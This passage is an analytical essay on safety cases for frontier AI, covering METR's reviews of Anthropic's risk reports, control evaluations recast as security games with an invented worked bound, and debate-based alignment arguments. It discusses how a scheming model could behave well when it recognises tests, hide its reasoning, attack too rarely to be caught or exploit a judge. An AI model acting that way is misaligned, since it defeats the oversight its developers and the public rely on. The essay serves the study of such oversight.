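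Confirmation theory was less useful. It measures how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The two reviewers who tried it found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They published verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. The team didn't assess its overall confidence in the case, since too many doubts remained unanswered.

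### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed five of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. It saw much more non-public material than Barrett and colleagues did, but in return it gave Anthropic some control over what METR published.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Access and control | METR on the conclusion | METR on the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Full report, written answers and an interview; Anthropic checked the review before publication | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
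| March 2026 | Risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Full report and answers to questions | Agreed | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Some non-public material | Agreed | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Internal report only; Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Agreed, as a best guess | Well short of ruling out misalignment |
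| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Extensive non-public data; Anthropic could redact non-public information | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold | Depended on evidence that METR mostly couldn't publish |

METR never rejected a conclusion, but in May 2026 it rejected the support for one outright.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of the five arguments, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for reports that company policy might later require. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR rated 16 of the report's claims on whether the reasoning was sound, whether Anthropic had given enough information, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. METR also graded the seriousness of its objections and judged that none was serious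 enough to affect the conclusion.

One of those two claims was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't said how complex a task had to be, and suggested defining complexity by how long the task takes. This mattered for the rest of the argument because recognising a test might be simple enough for a model to do without writing any reasoning down. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

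METR's access to Anthropic let it correct a factual error. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its reasoning instead of changing it. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had only the public report could hardly have found the mistake.

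METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had interviewed one by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the review before publication, and the company made no changes.

For the March 2026 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It reviewed both the original report and a revised version, and recommended that people read the review of the original, which lets them see the argument as Anthropic first made it, before the reviewers helped improve it.

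METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent or careless misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against a scheming model that waits for a better opportunity. A company also can't have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model for the first time.

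Of these reviews, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, most clearly separates Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence for it. Anthropic argued that there was little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. According to the review, the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse, and the framing of the questions unhelpful. Its own earlier research had found that people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

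The miscount is the easiest of these errors to demonstrate and probably the least important. If 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence, and with 15 answers the limit would be about 18%. A correct count wouldn't have helped much if employees are poor judges of what a model can do.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A referee who could only answer "accept" or "reject" could not have explained that the acceptance depended on this later evidence.

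### Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer report that covered misalignment and automated research. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release.

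Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with numbered subclaims. These are easier to review than a general assurance because readers can dispute each one separately, but outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong covert abilities | Ability tests on released models, but not on Model 2 |
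| 2. Misalignment that Anthropic knows about will cause little expected harm | Publicly known incidents, but not whether the company's own list is complete |
| 3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | The behaviour of earlier models, but not the details of training |
| 4. Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will cause little expected harm | Whether released models misbehave in particular contexts, but not that no other such contexts exist |
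| 5. Something would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Little without access to the company's safeguards |
| 6. Something is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Little without access to the company's safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough threats | Whether the report omits a plausible threat, which needs no special access |
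| 8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered is low | Little without knowing who could alter the models |

Claim 6 is closest to what a control evaluation measures, since it concerns what would happen if a model were misaligned and nobody knew. It is also the most cautiously worded of the claims about preventing a catastrophe, so Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on claim 3, that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

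The risk implied by Claims 3 and 6 together depends on what probabilities their wording represents. If "very unlikely" meant 1% and the safeguards had a 75% chance of working, the remaining risk would be 0.25%. If the figures were 10% and 55%, it would be 4.5%, or 18 times as high. Two reviewers could therefore agree with both claims as worded and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

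The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. An AI reviewer may well spot errors, but its approval is weak evidence here, because a scheming model would have a reason to approve.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be more dangerous. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. Someone reading only the public version would therefore probably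 have overrated claims 5 and 6.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that they didn't change any conclusions in response to its feedback. But a veto still makes a series of favourable reviews harder to interpret, because the public might never learn of an unfavourable review that a company blocked.

The terms were different when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated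 research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger is high.

METR used its right of disclosure in a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

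### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered no, without qualification.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

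The financial objections vary in strength. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out can be worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

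The remaining objections concern size and power. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour, but the objection about power doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly, because a reviewer who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be careful about how it criticises the company.

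METR's published record answers part of this criticism. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, and later that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could withdraw or redact information, but METR showed them the draft only as a courtesy, and they had no right to approve it.

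However, all five of METR's reviews of Anthropic accepted that the risk was low. We would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if METR was reluctant to say otherwise. The same difficulty arises when a red team finds no successful attack, and the remedy could be similar. Someone could give reviewers a report with deliberate mistakes, including some that overturn the conclusion, and see whether they point these out and reject the conclusion.

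Barrett and colleagues didn't depend on DeepMind for access, so they had less to lose by being blunt. They found undefined terms and doubtful premises, which anyone can find in a public document. Without access, they couldn't have discovered, as METR did, that a company had given a wrong answer about its own training. More access makes a review better informed, but it also gives the company more influence over the reviewer, unless someone else grants the access.

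### Which objections would a fixed game have prevented?

The reviewers' objections fall into four kinds, and stating the safety claim as a security game would have helped with some more than others.

| Kind of objection | Example from DeepMind's case | Example from Anthropic's reports | Would a fixed game have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | "Severe harm" and the deployed system | How complex a "complex" task is | Mostly |
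| Missing evidence | No threat modelling for the claim about employees | No account of how hard it would be to sabotage safety research | Partly |
| Faulty inference | Treating nine similar tests as separate evidence | Treating a model's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it can't do complex tasks | Partly |
| Differing judgement | Whether a case can stand with unanswered defeaters | Whether the models had crossed a warning threshold | Rarely |

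Before a security game starts, someone must define the system being tested and what counts as a win. To set one up, DeepMind would have had to say whether it was testing the model alone or the model together with its tools and overseers, and how much damage counted as severe. Reviewers then wouldn't have had to come up with their own definition, though they could still have thought DeepMind's was wrong, as critics did with the definitions in some early security proofs for internet encryption.

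Changing the argument itself would have helped most. Eleven of the 20 defeaters challenge DeepMind's first branch, the theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A control evaluation doesn't need this theory. It can test whether a model could do harm without much stealth, or by working faster than its reviewers can read, provided that the red team is strong enough and the human reviewers are as busy and trusting as they would be in real use.

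A game would not address one of the eleven, DeepMind's point that economic pressure might lead a developer to use weaker oversight than the safety case assumes. The game fixes the protocol for the test, but it can't ensure that the company keeps using that protocol afterwards.

When a safety argument lacks evidence, a game would mainly make the gap easier to see. If the rules require a success rate and number of runs for each strategy, a blank entry is obvious. The gap is less obvious in a diagram, where a short paragraph can be labelled "threat modelling and examples". A company could still redact the entry, though. The rules also wouldn't have corrected the survey of 16 employees, because it concerned whether a model can automate research, which isn't a contest between an attacker and a defender.

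An adversarial game would also make some faulty inferences unnecessary. For example, if a red team had measured the relevant attacks directly, Anthropic wouldn't need to infer what a model can't do from how easily people can jailbreak it. But a game with nine nearly identical tasks would exaggerate the evidence as much as DeepMind's tests did, so a referee would still have to ask how independent the tasks were and whether they resembled the real work.

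Differences of judgement are the hardest to resolve. METR and Anthropic's researchers saw much of the same confidential evidence about automated research, and both were very unsure how to interpret it. If Anthropic defined its warning threshold in advance as a specific test score, that would settle whether a model had crossed it, but the two organisations could still disagree about whether the score was a good indicator of danger.

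## Could control evaluations be reported in a form that referees can check?

A company might report that its red team caused harm in 1% of test runs. Readers care about the deployment, where the model itself would replace the red team's stand-in as the attacker, the work would be real, and the model might cause harms the test didn't measure. Any of these differences could make the deployment more dangerous than the test. A report that referees could check would give an upper bound on how much each difference can add to the risk, as a game-hopping proof does for each change between two games.

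Such a report would contain:

- a fixed game, which specifies the protocol, what the attacker knows and what counts as a win
- a claimed limit on the failure rate in deployment
- every step between the test and the deployment, with the largest loss of safety it could cause
- the assumptions behind each of these figures
- a result that would refute each assumption

### A worked chain

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company plans to use an AI model as a coding agent on projects of 200 tasks each. The model wins if it causes any harm on a given list during a project before anyone catches it. Each test run covers a whole project, so the failure rate already accounts for the model's repeated opportunities to attack.

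The evaluators can't watch a scheming model attack live projects, so they replace three parts of the deployment, one at a time.

| Game | Attacker | Projects | What counts as failure | How far the failure rate could exceed that of the next game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The real model, if it is scheming | Real | Real harm | 2% |
| 1 | The red team's stand-in | Real | Real harm | 1% |
| 2 | The red team's stand-in | Test | Real harm | 0.5% |
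| 3 | The red team's stand-in | Test | Measured harm | (measured failure rate: 1%) |

Write p₀ to p₃ for the failure rates in the four games. Then

p₀ ≤ p₁ + 2% ≤ p₂ + 3% ≤ p₃ + 3.5% ≤ 4.5%

The company can therefore claim that a scheming model would have at most a 4.5% chance of causing one of the listed harms in a project. The sum is valid even if the losses are related. Only losses in the dangerous direction count, so the claim still holds if the stand-in is a better attacker than the real model.

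### Which losses can evaluators measure?

The measured 1% is an upper limit on the attack's success rate. The evaluators could support it at 95% confidence by running the red team's best attack 300 times without a single success. A referee with access to the system could refute it by repeating the runs and finding that the attack succeeds much more than 1% of the time.

To estimate how much test projects understate the attack's success rate on real projects, the evaluators can replay finished company projects in an isolated copy of the system and make the same attack there. If the attack succeeds in 10 of 1,000 replays and 10 of 1,000 test runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate on replayed projects is at most about 0.7 percentage points higher than the rate on test projects. An allowance of 1% leaves a little room for the company's work to change after the test. A referee could challenge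 this allowance by showing that recent projects are easier to sabotage.

To estimate the loss from measuring harm imperfectly, specialists can examine a random sample of the runs that the test scored as harmless. If they find no missed harm in 600 runs, they can be 95% confident that the test missed harm in less than 0.5% of the runs it scored as harmless. This check doesn't cover harms that the specialists also can't recognise, or that would appear only months later.

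Each of these three figures has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all three together, the evaluators could allow each a 1.7% chance of error. The first figure would then need about 410 clean runs instead of 300.

No similar experiment can measure the loss from replacing the real model with a stand-in. The evaluators would need an equally capable model that they knew was scheming and that attacked as well as it could. They can test the red team on planted weaknesses, but this doesn't show how much better the model's own best plan might be. The 2% is therefore a judgement. A referee could refute it by finding one attack that the model could carry out and that beats the red team's best by more than two percentage points on replayed projects. Failing to find one wouldn't confirm the figure.

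The order of the steps confines this uncertainty to one step. Once the stand-in has replaced the model, every later comparison uses an attacker that the evaluators can run. If they had changed the projects first, they would have had to know how a scheming model behaves on both kinds of project.

The company could also report the bound as 2.5% + δ, where δ is the loss from using a stand-in. A referee who thinks δ could be 10% would then read the result as 12.5%, without redoing the rest of the analysis.

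### What the chain leaves out

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* lists seven assumptions behind the "harm control" argument that safeguards would prevent an unacceptable outcome even if the model tried to cause one. Most of them fit into the worked chain.

| Assumption | Place in the chain |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified every unacceptable outcome | The definition of a win |
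| The tests resemble realistic routes to harm | The losses from test projects and measured harm |
| Elicitation has brought out the model's full ability | The loss from using a stand-in |
| The red team is better than the model at defeating safeguards | The loss from using a stand-in |
| Both teams have good reasons to do their jobs well | The loss from using a stand-in, but hard to express as a number |
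| The safeguards stay effective over time | None |
| Nobody steals or tampers with the model | None |

Safeguards can weaken after the test, for instance because human reviewers become less alert when nothing goes wrong for months. The company could add another loss for this and estimate it by staging simulated attacks during deployment, which the paper also recommends. But a thief could run the model without any safeguards, so the report should treat theft as an event that ends the claim.

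The same paper works through an imaginary deployment in which the best attack succeeds 0.75% of the time in the final test, and a judge accepts this level of risk. The outline of the safety case lists five conditions for the test to represent the deployment, including that the red team missed no significantly better strategy and that the model's abilities won't grow significantly. It assigns no loss to any of them, so the 0.75% carries over unchanged to the deployment. If each condition added a loss of only 0.5 percentage points, the limit on the attack success rate in deployment would be 3.25%, more than four times as high.

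More recent safety-case templates have places to record such conditions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes reusable blueprints built from claims, arguments and evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent and adds defeaters and "warrants", which state what each step depends on. Defeaters correspond closely to the refutations in the proposed report, and warrants to its assumptions, so a developer could keep the existing notation and add a loss to each step.

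*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) already uses numbers in this way for settings where a person questions a language model over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each application must supply both figures.

### A safety case that combines proof and experiment

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set a precedent for combining theorems and test results in one safety argument. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. To make the agent honest, the company trains it through debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a human judges the debate, and the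 winner receives a reward.

The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it easily. Suppose one AI has written a long program and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a piece of shared software. In the end they disagree only about which version of that software the company has installed, which the judge can check without understanding the program.

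The safety case depends on four claims.

| Claim | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good strategies are feasible, and signs that more training brings little improvement | No reliable way to tell whether the agent avoids trying some winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
| An agent that plays this well makes few mistakes | A proof about the debate rules, and trial debates with human judges | No evidence yet that small errors won't change the outcome |
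| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Works only where a few errors can't do great damage |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Separate runs of the agent might coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They leave two of the boxes for evidence blank, so a referee can at least see where evidence is missing.

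### What the debate theorems prove

The proofs in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) are about the rules of the game. The paper analyses a version of debate in which one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

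They also cover cases in which people's judgements vary. A correct claim then wins at least three-fifths of the time if an honest debater defends it, and an incorrect one at most two-fifths of the time if an honest debater opposes it. The theorem assumes that small changes in people's judgements can't greatly change the answer. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would reduce the error rate to at most about 2%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of this proof in Lean, so a program has checked it.

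In this type of debate, somebody has to write out the full argument. Debates that break a claim into smaller ones avoid this, but a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. The opponent knows from a quick test that the claim is false. The debater then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. At least one of these smaller claims must be false, but to find it the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be infeasible. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

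*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. One debater, Alice, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains little from an argument with a hidden flaw because, without knowing where the flaw is, she can't reliably show that Bob is wrong.

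Their result about training requires that the AI can answer all the smaller questions, that its arguments are not too sensitive to small errors, and that training reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. Alice then answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is more than 95% if ε is 1%. But the first two conditions must hold for nearly every question. With three levels of smaller claims and a typical sensitivity of 4, each of these may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

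An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of sensitivity, which three of the authors later found and corrected. Buhl and colleagues had written their safety case with this protocol in mind, so a safety case can contain a mistake from a proof that its readers have no reason to doubt.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the result. Its guarantee applies to each question instead of to the average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Suppose a judge will accept a claim if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If at most half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she called supportive, the chance that she misdescribed it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four.

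If Alice had claimed only 50 supportive papers out of 99, one wrongly counted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to such errors. With three levels of claims like the two-thirds example, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 290 debates give him a 99% chance of catching one. Checking everything could mean examining 99³ claims, nearly a million. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do much better if it treats human judgement as a box that only returns answers.

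### What the theorems leave to experiment

In these theorems, human judgement defines the correct answer, but real judges make mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using 507 participants and ten scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Hearing a single AI argue for one side brought no improvement.

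Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that could have been chance. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate can reduce a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward. It also warns that models will probably learn to exploit the judge instead unless developers restrict the debaters. Word limits prevented this in its experiments but left critics less room to explain subtle errors.

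A report in the proposed format would need to include a separate loss for judges' mistakes. It couldn't apply the theorem's figure to the whole system, just as a control evaluation can't apply its test result to the whole deployment.

### Which alignment claims fit the format?

The 4.5% in the worked example is not evidence that the company's model is aligned. The red team replaces the model, so the figure would be the same whether the model is helpful or waiting for a chance to attack. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* divides the risk into the chance that a model can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it then causes harm. A control evaluation addresses only the last of these. The paper describes arguments about whether a model will scheme as too undeveloped to be the main support for a safety case.

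An alignment claim can fit the format if it concerns something a referee can observe under stated conditions. "The agent answers at most 1% of these questions incorrectly" fits, provided someone can establish the right answers. "The model can't tell tests from real work" also fits, and resembles IND-CPA. An evaluator would toss a coin to decide whether to show the model a test or a real task, then measure how much better than chance it identifies which one it saw. The evaluator would have to train the model to do this as well as it can, since a scheming model would have a reason to seem unable to tell.

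A scheming model might pass the tests even if it can't recognise them, because it might hold back when an attack seems too risky, or attack too rarely for the tests to catch it.

The claim "the model has no harmful goals" doesn't fit this form, because a referee couldn't determine the winner from the model's behaviour. Researchers would need a way to read the model's goals from its internal activity and to check that they had read them correctly.

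The debate safety case combines the two kinds of claim. Buhl and colleagues say it is debatable whether their argument is about control, alignment or both. They use training to make the agent honest most of the time, then assume that its remaining errors are as harmful as possible.

This assumption matters when they calculate whether the agent can make enough errors to sabotage a project. Suppose sabotage takes ten errors, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per project with an average error rate of 0.1%, or one error per project. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in a given project would be about one in 9 million. But a scheming agent could make no errors in nine projects and ten in the tenth. Its average error rate would be the same, but its chance of sabotaging a given project would be 10%.

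### The danger of false precision

A bound of 4.5% looks more exact than the judgement behind it. Suppose a referee is 90% sure that the worked chain is right, but thinks the model might always succeed if the chain is wrong. The chance of harm could then be as high as 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 14%. Most of that 14% comes from doubt about the chain itself, which the 4.5% bound doesn't include.

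Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case with only seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would have to be about 99.3% confident in each part. The researchers expected this to be very hard to achieve, but they found that trying to estimate the numbers could improve a safety case.

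A company could reduce the danger by reporting how large the uncertain loss would have to be to change its decision. Suppose it won't deploy the agent above a 5% failure rate, and the measured parts of the chain account for 2.5%. The claim then fails if the loss from using a stand-in exceeds 2.5%, so referees only have to judge whether the loss is below that figure. They may still be unable to tell 2% from 20%, and if so, the evaluation hasn't established the claim.

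Companies would have to make this judgement again for every new model, but they could check how good their past judgements were. If a company trained this year's stronger model to attack last year's protocol, it might find an attack that succeeds 6% of the time, where the red team's best attack succeeded only 1% of the time. An allowance of 2% would then look too small, provided that last year's model could have carried out the same attack. After several years of such comparisons, referees could see how often companies underestimate this loss.

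### Secrecy and looser safety cases

Companies may not want to publish their safeguards in full. A control evaluation assumes that the model knows the protocol, so publishing the protocol wouldn't invalidate the measured failure rate, but it could remove an extra margin of safety. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests keeping the details secret to make it harder for models to adapt to them.

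A company could give referees the full report in confidence and publish the chain, the figures and a list of what it removed. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can work this way, although readers have to trust the referees. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Later referees could use it to confirm they had the original.

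Some safety engineers would object to a fixed format even without these problems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that safety cases work because they are flexible and suited to a particular system, and criticise a proposal to turn them into hard standards. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. A company could easily use a table of losses in the same way.

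Feakins and colleagues also object to relying on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because the aircraft didn't crash when tested. A control chain leaves out most of the evidence about such decisions, such as why a company chose one training method over another. It also leaves out the organisation's culture, which they think may matter more as systems become more capable.

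Their criticism is a good reason not to use the chain as an entire safety case, but the chain could still support one claim within a broader argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats an informal safety argument as an approximation to a deductively valid proof. On that view, a developer can be as precise as the evidence for each claim allows, using numbers for the test results and prose for the choice of training method.

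### Would referees agree with one another?

The format is useful only if competent referees tend to reach similar conclusions from the same report. There is little direct evidence on this, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often ten AI safety researchers agreed on a related task, scoring research proposals written by an AI model. At first, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement reached 68% when they had discussed the proposals in pairs and reported strong confidence in their judgements.

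The final collection contains 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match these preferences 77% of the time. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

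In the researchers' discussions, 28% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. A fixed game could reduce misunderstandings, but referees would still disagree about how much better than a red team a scheming model might be.

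TASTE tested preferences between proposals, not the ability to check an argument. Referees may agree more when checking arguments, because an arithmetic mistake or a missing step is a mistake whatever their taste in research. Researchers could test this by describing one control evaluation both in ordinary prose and in the proposed format, with the same deliberate errors in each, and randomly assigning each referee one version. They could then compare how many errors each group found and how closely its members agreed about the remaining risk.
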